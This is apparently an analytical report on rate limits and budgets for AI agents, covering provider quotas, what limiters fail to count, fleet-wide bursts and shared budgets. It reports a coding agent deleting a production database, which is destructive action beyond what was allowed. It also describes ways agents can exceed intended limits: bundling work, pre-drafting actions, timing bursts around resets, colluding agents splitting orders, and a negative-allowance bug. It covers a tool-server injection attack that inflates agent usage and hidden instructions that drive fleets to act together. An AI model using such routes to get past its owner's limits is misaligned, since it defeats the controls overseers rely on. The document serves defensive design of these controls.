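The next size up, the t3.micro, has two processors and earns 12 credits an hour, enough to run both at 10% indefinitely. After a completely idle day it has 288 credits. At full speed it uses two credits a minute and earns 0.2, so its balance falls by 1.8 a minute and lasts 288/1.8 = 160 minutes. In that time it does 320 processor-minutes of work, ten times what it would do at its 10% baseline. Then it gradually slows to 10%. Its average over the idle day and the burst together is exactly 10%.

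Each machine in the table below can store at most the credits it earns in one day, so the length of its burst depends only on its baseline. If the baseline is a fraction f of full speed, a full balance lasts 24 × f/(1 − f) hours at full speed.

| Machine | Processors | Credits earned per hour | Maximum balance | Baseline | Full speed after an idle day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t3.nano | 2 | 6 | 144 | 5% | 1 h 16 min |
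| t3.micro | 2 | 12 | 288 | 10% | 2 h 40 min |
| t3.small | 2 | 24 | 576 | 20% | 6 h |
| t3.large | 2 | 36 | 864 | 30% | 10 h 17 min |
| t3.2xlarge | 8 | 192 | 4,608 | 40% | 16 h |

A second idle day does not increase any of these figures. A stopped T3 machine keeps its credits for seven days. The older T2 machines lose theirs when they stop, but in standard mode they receive some extra credits at launch, so a new machine can burst before it has earned any.

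The figures in the table apply only in AWS's standard mode. T3 machines start in unlimited mode by default, which lets a machine that has used up its saved credits keep running at full speed on borrowed ones. The machine repays them from credits it earns later, and AWS charges for the excess if average use over 24 hours is above the baseline. An owner who wants credits to limit an agent's processing, rather than just determine the bill, has to choose standard mode.

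### Monthly caps on top of per-minute limits

A provider can also limit the same customer over both a short period and a long one. PyrateLimiter's documentation gives the example of a service that allows 500 requests an hour, 1,000 a day and 10,000 in four weeks. An agent working at the full hourly rate would use up the daily quota in two hours, and ten such days would use up the four-week quota. The library rejects a set of limits if a longer period has a higher average rate than a shorter one, because the longer period's limit would never take effect.

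Anthropic combines per-minute limits on its API with a spend cap for each calendar month. The cap is $500 for customers on the Start tier, $1,000 on Build and $200,000 on Scale. The time it takes to reach the cap at the full permitted rate is:

```
hours = monthly cap / (60 * (I * input price + O * output price))
```

Here I and O are the permitted input and output tokens per minute, in millions, and the prices are in dollars per million tokens. On the Start tier, a customer may send Claude Opus 5.5 two million input tokens and receive 400,000 output tokens a minute, or 144 million tokens an hour in total. The table uses an average price of $1 per million tokens, which is a round number for illustration and not Anthropic's price. At an average of $5, the hour figures in the table would be a fifth as large.

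| Tier | Opus 5.5 tokens per hour | Monthly cap | Hours to reach the cap at $1 per million | Average price at which the cap would last 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 144 million | $500 | 3.5 | $0.005 per million |
| Build | 360 million | $1,000 | 2.8 | $0.004 per million |
| Scale | 720 million | $200,000 | 278 | $0.39 per million |

The last column does not depend on the assumed price. On the two lower tiers, an agent running at full speed all month would reach the cap unless a million tokens cost half a cent or less. At any higher price, the monthly cap limits the total, and the per-minute limits determine how quickly the agent can reach it. Moving from Start to Build shortens the time needed to reach the cap, because the token limits rise 2.5-fold while the cap only doubles.

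An agent could spend faster than the table suggests. Anthropic charges for input it has cached from an earlier request, at a lower price than new input, but does not count it towards the per-minute token limit. If 80% of an agent's input comes from the cache, a limit of two million tokens a minute lets it send ten million. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also have separate per-minute limits, so an agent can use both at full speed at the same time, with both counting towards the same monthly cap.

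When a customer reaches the cap, Anthropic pauses API use until midnight UTC on the first of the next month, unless the customer asks for a higher limit sooner. The error message includes the date on which access returns. Customers can also set a lower limit for the whole account or for one workspace. The boundary effect applies here too. At $1 per million tokens, an agent on the Start tier could spend $500 in the last three and a half hours of one month and another $500 in the first three and a half hours of the next. The agent would then have spent $1,000 in seven hours, even if its owner thinks of $500 a month as about $17 a day.

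### Weekly limits on Claude Code

Claude Code subscribers originally paid a fixed monthly price and got a usage allowance for every five hours, with no limit over longer periods. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly limits from late August. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, and that one had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Anthropic estimated that the new limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

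The five-hour limit had capped each burst but left the weekly total very high. A week contains more than 33 five-hour windows, and a program that runs continuously can use them all. In an email to subscribers, Anthropic told users of the $100 plan to expect 140 to 280 hours a week with the model Sonnet 4 and 15 to 35 with the larger Opus 4. The user thebestmoshe shared the email on a discussion site in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. A week has only 168 hours, so a subscriber could reach the top of the Sonnet range only by running more than one copy at once. Anthropic added that people who did so would reach their limits sooner.

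According to Vonk, the weekly limit resets at a fixed point every seven days, while the five-hour window starts with the user's first message. Vonk calls this window "rolling", but unlike a sliding window, it restores the whole allowance at once. The user can also choose when the window ends by choosing when to start it. A user could send a short message at 9:00, spend the full allowance between 13:50 and 14:00, then open a new window with the next message and spend a second allowance. Woolf reports something similar with Codex, where the weekly clock stopped after each of OpenAI's unscheduled resets until Woolf sent a prompt.

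Anthropic changed both limits several times in 2026. It permanently doubled the five-hour allowance on May 6, according to Vonk. A week later it temporarily raised the weekly limits by 50% and left the five-hour limits unchanged, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026). After extending the temporary increase several times, it replaced it with a permanent increase of 25% over the original weekly limits from September 14. In the announcement, which Reece (2026) quotes, Anthropic acknowledged that this was a 17% cut from the temporary level.

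On October 30 Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, which it renamed Ultra. Prices and weekly limits stayed the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Newer accounts may keep a temporary limit until Anthropic has verified them, to prevent fraud and abuse. The cheaper Pro and Max plans still have five-hour limits, as 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) reported the next day. OpenAI had temporarily lifted its own five-hour limit on Codex in July.

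林 (2026) reports in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* that Ultra subscribers get ten times the weekly allowance of the Pro plan, with a separate weekly cap on the Fable model. The allowance resets at a fixed time assigned to each account. According to Woolf, five-hour quotas spread the load on the servers, while weekly quotas stop a customer from using a month's allowance in one day and then cancelling. Anthropic has kept the weekly limit for Ultra but removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers, so their agents can use the whole week's allowance in one long burst. If they time the burst for just before the reset, they can continue straight into the next week's allowance.

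## What the limiter does not count

A rate limit caps only what it counts. A token bucket with a capacity of 60 lets an agent use 60 credits at once. If each credit covers one request and a request can carry 1,000 operations, that burst can contain 60,000 operations. The owner therefore has to know what one credit covers to know how large a burst is.

### What each unit misses

Providers and owners limit agents by requests, tokens, compute time, money or effects on the world, such as emails sent or files deleted. Some very different jobs count the same under each unit.

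| Unit | Two jobs that can use the same allowance |
|---|---|
| Requests | A lookup that takes 50 milliseconds and a response that takes 90 seconds |
| Tokens | A short poem and a command of the same length that deletes a database |
| Compute time | A second spent sorting a list and a second spent sending emails |
| Money | A dollar's worth of an expensive model and a dollar's worth of a cheap one that does five times as much |
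| Effects | An email to one colleague and an email to a list of 10,000 customers |

The first example comes from Amazon's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, which describes a gateway between agents and the models and tools they use. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, found that counting requests could become expensive. Its AI coding assistant, Copilot, gave subscribers a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could use as much of the allowance as an autonomous session lasting several hours. GitHub (2026) called this arrangement unsustainable once long sessions became common, and on June 1 it switched to credits based on the number of tokens and the price of the model.

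Tokens follow the cost of running a model much more closely, but a limiter may count them late. Amazon's gateway deducts only the estimated input before it forwards a request, and counts the output only when the response arrives. Suppose a user with a limit of 80,000 tokens a minute starts 50 requests at once, each with 1,000 tokens of input. The gateway deducts 50,000 tokens and lets all the requests through. If each response is 10,000 tokens long, the user consumes 550,000 tokens, nearly seven times the limit.

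A limit on compute time protects machines, but an agent can do a lot of harm with very little compute. A script that sends prepared emails mostly waits for the mail server, so it might send 1,440 of them with a few seconds of processor time. A spending cap has a similar weakness, and the amount of work it allows depends on the model's price. In a 2026 price list for Anthropic's batch service, a dollar bought 400,000 input tokens for Claude Opus 4.7 or two million for the smaller Haiku 4.5. A cap on model spending also does not count what the agent spends through its tools, for example by placing an order.

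Counting effects comes closest to measuring what an owner worries about, but the limiter has to recognise each effect and its size. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The founder said that a single API call removed the database and its backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. A limit of one request an hour would have allowed that call, and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

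A service can count several units at once. GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* allows most users 5,000 requests an hour, with at most 100 at the same time. It also allows 90 seconds of processor time per minute and 900 points per minute on one part of the API, where most reads count as one point and most changes or deletions count as five. A separate limit covers new content, generally 80 items a minute and 500 an hour, and includes anything the user creates on the website. An agent posting comments at full speed would reach the hourly content limit in just over six minutes, long before it had made 5,000 requests. But a deletion usually counts as five points, whatever it deletes. An owner could instead weight each action by the loss it might cause, although an agent might then split a large action into small ones that count for less.

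### Bundling

An agent can do more work within the same count by bundling many operations into one request, using input that the limiter exempts, or preparing work in advance. Most of this is ordinary efficiency, not abuse. Providers build these features, recommend them and often charge customers less for using them. But an owner who overlooks them will underestimate what an agent can do within its limits.

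According to GitHub's documentation, its storage system for large files bundles 100 files into each request by default, so a limit of 3,000 requests a minute allows 300,000 files a minute.

Anthropic lets customers submit model requests in batches when they don't need an immediate answer. An earlier version of its guide allowed 10,000 requests per batch and applied rate limits to the submissions "rather than the number of requests in a batch". According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, a batch can now hold 100,000 requests or 256 megabytes, whichever comes first, and limits also apply to the requests waiting inside batches. A Start tier customer can make 1,000 calls a minute to the batch service. If Anthropic limited only those calls, the customer could submit 100 million requests a minute. But the Start tier also has a limit of 200,000 waiting requests, which two full batches reach.

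The waiting limit counts requests regardless of their length, so the size limit matters too. Zheng and colleagues measured a median input of about 70,000 tokens. At about four bytes per token, a request with that input takes up about 280 kilobytes, so only about 900 fit in a batch.

Anthropic limits batches separately from the standard API, so batches add to the number of requests a customer can make. Most batches finish within an hour. If the token limits and the monthly spend cap allowed it, a Start customer could therefore have 200,000 short requests processed in batches and send up to 240,000 more to Opus 5.5 through the standard API in the same hour. Batches also cost half the standard price, so a $500 cap covers work that would otherwise cost $1,000.

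Tool calls made through code are another form of bundling. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a feature that lets Claude write a script to make the calls instead of requesting them one at a time. In its example, one script checks the expenses of 20 employees and returns only the names of those who exceeded their budgets, which replaces 20 rounds of model work with one.

Scripting tool calls mostly saves tokens, because the model never reads the intermediate results. Anthropic estimates that ten direct tool calls use about ten times as many tokens as a script that makes the same calls and returns a summary. In Anthropic's tests, scripting cut billed input tokens by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, without reducing accuracy. It doesn't help when the model has to think about each result before making the next call, and on a customer-service benchmark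 of that kind, costs rose by about 8%.

A script therefore lets an agent do more under a limit on tokens or model turns, but not necessarily under a limit on tool calls. Anthropic counts each tool call made from code individually towards its rate limits, but an owner's limiter may not. If the limiter checks each tool call before the call runs, and one of the tools can execute any command, it will count a script that sends 1,440 emails as one call, while a limiter at the mail server would count all 1,440 emails.

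Delaying calls from a script can also cause an action to happen twice. Claude's script stops waiting for a result after about four minutes, and Claude then typically retries the call. If the limiter still has the original call in its queue, both could run.

A single request to an agent can bundle several others. In Amazon's example, a user sends one request to an agent that answers questions about documentation, and the agent then makes several requests to a search tool and a model. The user's limits apply to those requests only if the agent passes on the user's identity. If the agent signs in as itself, Amazon advises the owner to set separate limits for it.

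### Cached input

Each request an agent sends to the model includes the conversation so far, so much of the text is repeated. Anthropic can cache a processed copy of the repeated text, and its per-minute limits count input written to the cache but not input read from it.

If a share h of the input comes from the cache, a limit of L tokens a minute allows L/(1 − h) input tokens a minute in total. The table uses the Start tier's limit for Opus 5.5, which is two million tokens a minute, and the median input per request from Zheng and colleagues' data.

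| Share of input read from the cache | Total input per minute | Requests per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 million | 29 |
| 80% | 10 million | 143 |
| 90% | 20 million | 286 |
| 95% | 40 million | 571 |

An agent that reads 95% of its input from the cache can thus take 20 times as many steps per minute as one that reads none. Other limits eventually stop the increase. The same customer is limited to 400,000 output tokens a minute, enough for about 2,100 responses of the median length (188 tokens).

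The gain under the monthly spend cap is smaller because cached input still costs money. If, for illustration, cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, ten million input tokens at an 80% cache rate would cost as much as 2.8 million new tokens. Without the cache, the customer could send only two million tokens under the same rate limit, so caching would allow five times the input for 1.4 times the cost.

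The exemption makes sense if the limit is meant to share computing capacity, because reading from the cache takes less work. But the exemption also makes the limit a poor guide to how fast an agent can act. An agent far into a long task repeats most of its input, so it comes closest to the bottom row of the table.

### Work prepared in idle time

An agent can also use quiet periods to work out things it will need later. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sleep-time Compute* by splitting mathematics problems into a background description and a question. The models first received only the background and wrote down any conclusions that might be useful. They then received the question with their notes. For comparison, the same models also received the background and the question at the same time.

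The problems came from two existing collections, one of school-level word problems and one of competition mathematics. With notes, the models reached the same accuracy using about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. More preparation raised accuracy further with a similar number of tokens, by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems. But OpenAI's o1 gained little, and on the word problems the models did slightly better without notes when they could use many tokens to answer.

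Preparation does not necessarily reduce total work. Lin and colleagues found that it lowered the average cost per question by a factor of 2.5 when ten questions shared the same background, but they assumed that tokens used while someone waits for an answer cost ten times as much as tokens used in advance. The saving shrank when fewer questions shared a background. Preparation worked best when the question was easy to predict. In a test on software projects, where the agent had to find the files to edit, it saved only about a third of the tokens at low budgets and made results worse at high ones.

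Later studies applied the idea to shorter and longer pauses. In *IdleSpec* (2026), agents drafted possible next steps while they waited for a tool to return its result. This raised the average accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 50.5% to 55.6% on two sets of research questions. The paper also measured the tokens that a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, used on the middle difficulty level of one set:

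| Method | Tokens while waiting | Tokens afterwards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra planning | 0 | 7,126 | 26.4% |
| Planning after each result | 0 | 12,234 | 32.2% |
| Drafting plans while waiting | 5,284 | 5,966 | 31.8% |

Planning in advance gave nearly the same accuracy as planning afterwards and used half as many tokens after the results arrived, but total token use was only 8% lower. Most of the gain came from doing the work earlier, which is also what banking does. *IdleSpec* found that Lin and colleagues' method was less suited to agents because it used only 13.7% of the waiting time on one benchmark and sometimes reduced accuracy. Agents often cannot predict what a tool will return.

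*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses the time between a user's requests to predict what the user will want next, look up the information and store it in memory. In simulated conversations, it completed tasks in 14.8% fewer turns and made 28.1% fewer unsupported claims than an agent that waited to be asked. The test favours preparation because Hu and colleagues wrote the 200 scenarios to contain needs that an agent could predict.

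### Why capacity does not limit preparation

All three studies measured how preparation affects answers. They did not test whether it helps an agent act faster under a rate limit, but the same saving would apply to any limiter that counts preparation and the final action in the same unit.

Suppose each task takes k credits to prepare and m credits to finish. With a full bucket of b credits, an agent that has prepared nothing can complete b/(k + m) tasks. If it has already done the preparation, it can complete b/m. For example, if the bucket holds 60 credits and each task takes nine credits to prepare and one to finish, preparing in advance increases the burst from six tasks to 60.

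The agent has still used credits for all of the work. At a refill rate of ten credits a minute, it needs 54 minutes to prepare 60 tasks and another six to fill the bucket, so it averages one task a minute over the hour. A limiter would record 54 minutes of steady activity, six minutes of no activity and a burst no larger than the bucket's capacity.

The burst can be far larger if the limiter does not count the final step. Suppose it counts only model requests, and the agent uses nine of them to research and draft each email. At ten requests a minute, the agent can draft 1,440 emails in 21.6 hours. It then needs only one more request to start a script that sends them all. Reducing the bucket's capacity from 60 to 1 would not prevent this, because the agent can draft the emails at a steady pace without saving credits.

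The bucket's capacity limits only the credits stored in it. The drafts are stored in files outside the bucket, so they survive every reset. An agent could use an expiring weekly quota to prepare work for the following week. Some of that work may go stale, and some of the agent's predictions will be wrong, but neither problem sets a maximum on the number of drafts. To limit the burst of emails, the owner has to count emails as they are sent.

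### Caps on each message

An owner can also set a strict cap on too small a unit of work. Many systems limit the length of each model response, but an agent may produce many responses during one task. If the cap is M tokens and the task takes n turns, the agent can produce up to n × M tokens.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Max Tokens* how an attacker could exploit this. They changed the text a tool server showed to an agent so that the agent called the same tool repeatedly and wrote a long message each time. At the end, the server returned the correct result and the agent usually completed the user's task, so the attack is hard to notice from the answer alone.

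Zhou and colleagues tested six models on two collections of tasks, with a cap of 16,384 tokens per response. The largest increase in average output per task was by a factor of 658, from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest was by a factor of about 65, from 1,298 to 85,037. The attack worked and the agent still gave a correct answer in 76% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the tasks. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same machines.

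A limit on requests would miss most of this growth, because the attack makes each request longer as well as adding more of them. Asking the model to check its own behaviour, or a separate safety model to review the whole exchange, detected fewer than 3% of the attacks. These checks mainly screen for dangerous content, and the attack inflates the bill without producing any.

Caps on the total tokens or tool calls in a session limited the maximum cost but did not stop the attack, which adapted to use as much of the allowance as it could. A generous cap can therefore still be expensive. The limit of 100 model calls per run in *Bounded Autonomy*, at 16,384 tokens per response, would allow about 1.6 million output tokens.

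Zhou and colleagues used a simulated agent and tasks that each needed only one tool, so the increases could be larger or smaller in real products. *Clawdrain* (2026) examines the same kind of attack on agents built with OpenClaw, a system for running personal assistants. Even without an attacker, an agent stuck in a loop can keep every response under the cap while the task's total usage keeps rising.

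## Bursts that add up across many agents

An owner who runs many agents usually gives each one its own rate limit. If 50 agents have separate token buckets, all of them can burst in the same second. Each agent stays within its limit, but together they can take 50 times as many actions as the owner allowed any one of them.

### The fleet bound

If n agents each have their own bucket, the fleet can take at most n times the b + rt actions that one bucket allows in an interval of length t:

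```
n * (b + r*t) = n*b + n*r*t
```

The fleet reaches this bound when every agent starts with a full bucket and uses its credits as fast as they come. In effect, the fleet has one bucket with capacity nb and refill rate nr. If the agents have different buckets, the owner can add up the capacities and the refill rates. *Guaranteed Quality of Service* (Shenker, 1997), an internet standard for reserving network capacity, combines traffic limits this way and adds up the peak rates too. It also defines a "merged" limit, which takes the largest rate and the largest bucket in the group. A merged limit covers any one sender but not all of them together, so an owner who judges a fleet by its highest individual limit will underestimate what the fleet can do.

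The agent in the earlier example, with b = 60, r = 1 a second and a peak rate of ten a second, can take 66 actions in 6.5 seconds. Fifty such agents can take 3,300 in the same time. Their peak rates add up as well, so a larger fleet does more in each burst without giving the owner any more time to notice.

An owner can hold a fleet of n agents to a burst of 60 by giving each agent's bucket a capacity of 60/n, but this works only for up to 60 agents. Each bucket must hold at least one whole credit to let any action through, so 1,000 agents with full, separate buckets can take at least 1,000 actions at once. If the agents share a single bucket, they can take at most b + rt actions in time t, however many agents there are.

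The fleet bound is a worst case, and how often a fleet comes near it depends on whether its agents burst for the same reasons. Suppose each of 50 agents bursts 1% of the time. If they burst independently, five or more will burst at once only about 0.015% of the time, and all 50 practically never will. If the same alert triggers every agent's burst, all 50 will burst together whenever it arrives.

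### The same sum in data centres

Network engineers face this problem when many computers send to one place. *Silo* (Jang, Sherry and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that gives each virtual machine in a data centre its own token bucket. If n senders may each burst one packet, the queue at a shared link can reach n packets even when their combined average rate is below the link's capacity.

The Silo paper gives an example in which a customer rents nine machines, each of which may burst 100 kilobytes. An ordinary placement program puts eight of them on two servers and the ninth on a third. If the eight all send a burst to the ninth, 800 kilobytes reach the switch twice as fast as it can pass them on. Half of the data has to wait, but the switch can store only 300 kilobytes, so it drops the other 100. The placement program had checked the average rates, which were fine. Silo instead puts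 three machines on each server. At most six can then send to a machine on another server, and the queue peaks at 300 kilobytes, which the switch can store.

Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2021), in *SWP*, estimate the worst-case queue at roughly the bucket size times the number of senders. With 1,000 servers and 10-kilobyte buckets, the queue would be 10 megabytes. A 100-gigabit-per-second link would take 0.8 milliseconds to clear it, compared with a round trip of 0.01 milliseconds in their experiments. To keep the delay constant as the network grows, the operator has to shrink every bucket in proportion, which makes bursty senders wait longer before they can send.

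Zhao and colleagues avoid this trade-off by planning for 99% of messages instead of the worst case. Part of the saving comes from letting different kinds of traffic share spare capacity, which works if their bursts are uncorrelated. That assumption may be reasonable for unrelated programs in a large data centre, but it is a poor one for 50 copies of one agent that all read the same news.

### Fifty purchasing agents

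*The Irreversibility Budget*, by Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, simulates fifty agents that share a trigger and buy supplies for a company, each for its own product line. Software caps every order at $50,000 and limits how often each agent can buy. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure is the part of the purchase price it could not recover. On average, it can recover 75%.

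Each run lasts 1,000 time steps. In an ordinary step, an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of proposing a purchase, so the whole fleet proposes one about every 40 steps. A supplier's price alert then reaches all the agents, and the chance rises to 1 in 20 for 50 steps. At these rates, the fleet would propose about 125 purchases during the alert and 24 in the rest of the run. Each agent proposes only two or three purchases during the alert, with a median value of about $15,000, so no single agent's behavior stands out.

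Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times. With only the caps on individual agents, exposure went over the company's tolerance in every run and averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. They then added a shared ledger, which handles each purchase in three steps:

1. A trusted service looks up a charge for the purchase. The agent has no say in it. In the main simulation the charge is 52% of the price, which is enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases.
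2. The software checks whether the charge fits within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company.
3. If the charge fits all three, the software reserves it in all of them at once and lets the purchase go ahead. Otherwise it refuses the purchase.

With the ledger, exposure stayed within the tolerance in all 300 runs and averaged 0.48 times the tolerance. The gap between the two results widened as the fleet grew:

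| Agents | Average exposure with individual caps only | In dollars | Per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 times the tolerance | $600,000 | $12,000 |
| 200 | 9.7 times | $2.4 million | $12,000 |
| 1,000 | 48 times | $12 million | $12,000 |

With the ledger, exposure stayed near 0.48 times the tolerance at every size. With ten agents, the individual caps were enough.

The overshoot reaches 48 times because the simulation adds agents while keeping the tolerance at $250,000. Exposure per agent is the same in every row. Split among 1,000 agents, the tolerance is $250 each, far less than the price of a typical order. A company with 20 times as many purchasing agents would probably accept a larger total loss, and if its tolerance grew in proportion, the overshoot would be 2.4 times at every size. The growth is the fleet bound expressed in dollars, and it matters most to an owner who adds agents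 without reconsidering the limits on each.

The ledger kept the fleet within its tolerance by refusing most of the burst. It allowed all the routine purchases before the alert but only 14% of those the alert prompted. Once the budget was used up, it also refused ordinary purchases until the next day's budget arrived. Doubling the budget left more room for the burst, but exposure then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried letting a separate authority approve up to 50 more actions in each period. That restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted.

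### Splitting, stopping and pacing

Agents can evade a cap on individual orders by splitting a large order into smaller ones. In one version of the simulation, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to stay under the cap. The individual caps let all of it through, and total exposure reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000, however finely the agents split the transfer. (At 52 cents on the dollar, a budget of $250,000 can cover at most $481,000 of purchases.) Adding a rule that no agent could use more than 5% of the budget cut the amount let through to $200,000.

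A circuit breaker, which stops the whole fleet once losses reach the tolerance, seems simpler but depends on timely information. With instant information, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 steps, they ended at 2.2 times, nearly as bad as with no breaker, because the alert also lasts 50 steps and the buying was over before the breaker acted.

The ledger works less well against an attacker who spreads purchases over time. When a campaign ran across three budget periods, 72% of it got through because the ledger reset at the start of each period. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also tried a ledger that covered all three periods, with a limit of 1.5 times the tolerance, and found that it either blocked ordinary work or made no difference. Their other figures point to a probable reason. Routine demand uses about 85% of the budget in each period, or 2.55 budgets over three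 periods, so a limit of 1.5 would run out during the second. A limit high enough for the routine work would leave room for much of the campaign. Limits on totals work poorly when the harmful activity is small compared with normal business and resembles it.

### Charging for the likely loss

Unlike an ordinary spending cap, which counts the full price of an order, the ledger counts only the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other recovery, so a refundable order uses less of the budget than a final one. With a mix of both types, the ledger let through 1.8 times as much business as a cap on the full price, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that ignored the type of order. The gain fell to 1.2 times when the types were more alike.

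All of this depends on the charges being right. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways for them to be wrong:

| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| Charges half as large as they should be | Exposure over the tolerance in 32% of runs |
| Charges four times too large | Only 5% of proposed business goes through |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | $1.0 million gets through; over the tolerance in 77% of runs |
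| The alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | Over the tolerance in 59% of runs |

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend setting charges high when in doubt, because people complain if excessive charges make their orders fail, while charges that are too low go unnoticed until losses occur.

The case in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. When many agents buy the same goods for the same reason, they may all have to sell them back at the same bad moment. An average order then loses 75% of its price instead of 25%, but the ledger still charges 52%, so a full ledger would mean losses of about 1.4 times the tolerance. Raising the charge once the alert begins helps only if the software detects the alert very quickly. With a delay of five steps, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and a delay of ten steps was no better than never detecting the alert.

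These tests are more informative than the perfect score in the main simulation, because there the researchers drew the losses from a known distribution and set the charge from the same one. A full ledger covers around 30 purchases, whose losses would have to average more than twice the expected figure before the company exceeded its tolerance, so with the right charge the ledger could hardly fail. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their safety results are optimistic because they constructed the charges instead of learning them from experience. A real company might estimate the loss on returned stock quite well, but it has much less evidence for estimating the loss from a leaked customer list. The overshoot of 2.4 times also depends on the chosen parameters, above all the hundredfold jump in buying. The simulation does show that limits on each agent do not limit the total, which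 would be true for any parameters.

### Whether agents act alike

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 records of agents at work from two public benchmarks to see whether real agents respond together to a shared trigger. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material they read. The researchers looked for actions with outside effects, such as payments, refunds, deletions and sent messages.

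Outside actions made up 22% of tool calls. A single agent typically took few of them, mostly near the end of its task, so individual agents rarely burst. But agents in the same situation tended to act alike. In τ-bench, the task predicted which outside action an agent would take far better than chance. In AgentDojo, an average of 84% of the agents that met the same hidden instruction took the same outside action, though their users had given them different tasks. The lowest share for any instruction was 48%.

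The records do not establish that the situation the ledger addresses is "the common case", as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude. The τ-bench "fleets" are repeated attempts at one task, and agents that all received the same refund request would be expected to mostly issue refunds. The AgentDojo fleets all encountered an instruction written to make agents act. Neither benchmark measures how often a real company's agents share a trigger, or whether they would respond within the same few minutes. The AgentDojo result is still worrying for owners whose agents read a shared mailbox or web page, because a single planted message could trigger most of the fleet.

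### Several agents on one budget

A shared budget removes the factor n from the fleet bound, but only if the software prevents agents from spending the same money twice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets and 47 related reports, such as requests for missing budget controls. Eleven of the 110 entries concern agents that hand work to helpers running in parallel. The collection started from projects with known cost problems, so it does not show how common such problems are.

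Khan reproduced the fault with three helpers that shared a budget of 60 units and made model calls that used 23 units each. Each helper checked the balance before its call and recorded its usage afterwards. All three checked before any had recorded usage, so they all went ahead and together used 69 units. Khan then compared two remedies. In the first, a helper locks the budget while it reserves an estimated 31 units for its call, and later returns what it did not use. In the second, each helper gets a third of the budget in advance.

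| Method | Budget | Helpers that ran | Units spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget with lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Split budget | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan set the model to give almost identical answers, so the 30 trials show how the fault works but don't measure how often it would occur. The remedies are safe but wasteful when money is tight. A budget of 60 could have paid for two calls, but the lock allowed only one because the estimates for two calls came to 62. The split allowed none because a share of 20 was less than the estimate for one call.

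Showing agents their shared total is a weaker remedy than enforcing the limit. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gave teams of three agents (a planner, an executor and a verifier) a joint limit of 20 commands on a software task. In five runs without enforcement, the teams issued 57 to 72 commands. When they could see the running count, the median fell to 29, but four of the five runs still went over the limit. When the software blocked the 21st command, every run stopped at exactly 20. Fixed quotas of 14 commands for the executor and six for the verifier also prevented overruns. Neither method of enforcement lowered the teams' average score. The study covered one task and one model, with only five runs per method, so the scores could easily differ elsewhere.

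In an earlier trial, Heng's enforced limit made no difference because it counted entries in an internal record. The teams ran between 22 and 67 commands that it did not count.

### Where to attach the limit

An owner can attach a limit to each key (the credential a program uses to identify itself), agent, organisation or line of delegation. The combined limit grows with the number of whichever one the owner chooses. If the limit is per key, for example, two keys allow twice as much as one.

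If a rate limit applies to each key or each agent, the total usage it allows grows with the number of keys or agents. This total can grow quickly if agents can start helpers. Suppose every agent may make 100 tool calls. If one agent starts ten helpers and each of those starts ten more, the 111 agents can make 11,100 calls in total, although the owner approved only one agent with 100 calls.

Anthropic sets its rate limits per organisation, so 50 agents on one customer's account share one bucket for each model. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute caps one workspace at 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. Workspace limits can add up to more than the organisation's limit, but that limit still applies. An owner can therefore give five workspaces 20,000 each, so that any of them can be busy while the others are quiet, and the total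 is still capped at 40,000.

An organisation-level limit suits the purchasing agents, which have no common parent, but it would have to count their orders rather than their use of the model.

A limit on a line of delegation covers an agent and all the helpers it starts, directly or indirectly. *Concordat* and *Agent libOS* implement this kind of limit differently. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that splits the budget. When an agent hands over work, the library gives the helper an allowance and deducts it from the parent's. If the parent has a limit on tokens, tool calls or dollars, it cannot create a helper without a limit. In the example above, the agent and all its helpers would share 100 calls.

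Version 0.0.3 of Concordat had a bug that undid this protection. It accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 10 calls left could give a helper -5 and end up with 15. Sikaroudi fixed this in version 0.0.4, which requires every amount to be finite and at least zero. The mistake is easy to make because the subtraction is correct for every amount an honest programmer would think to try.

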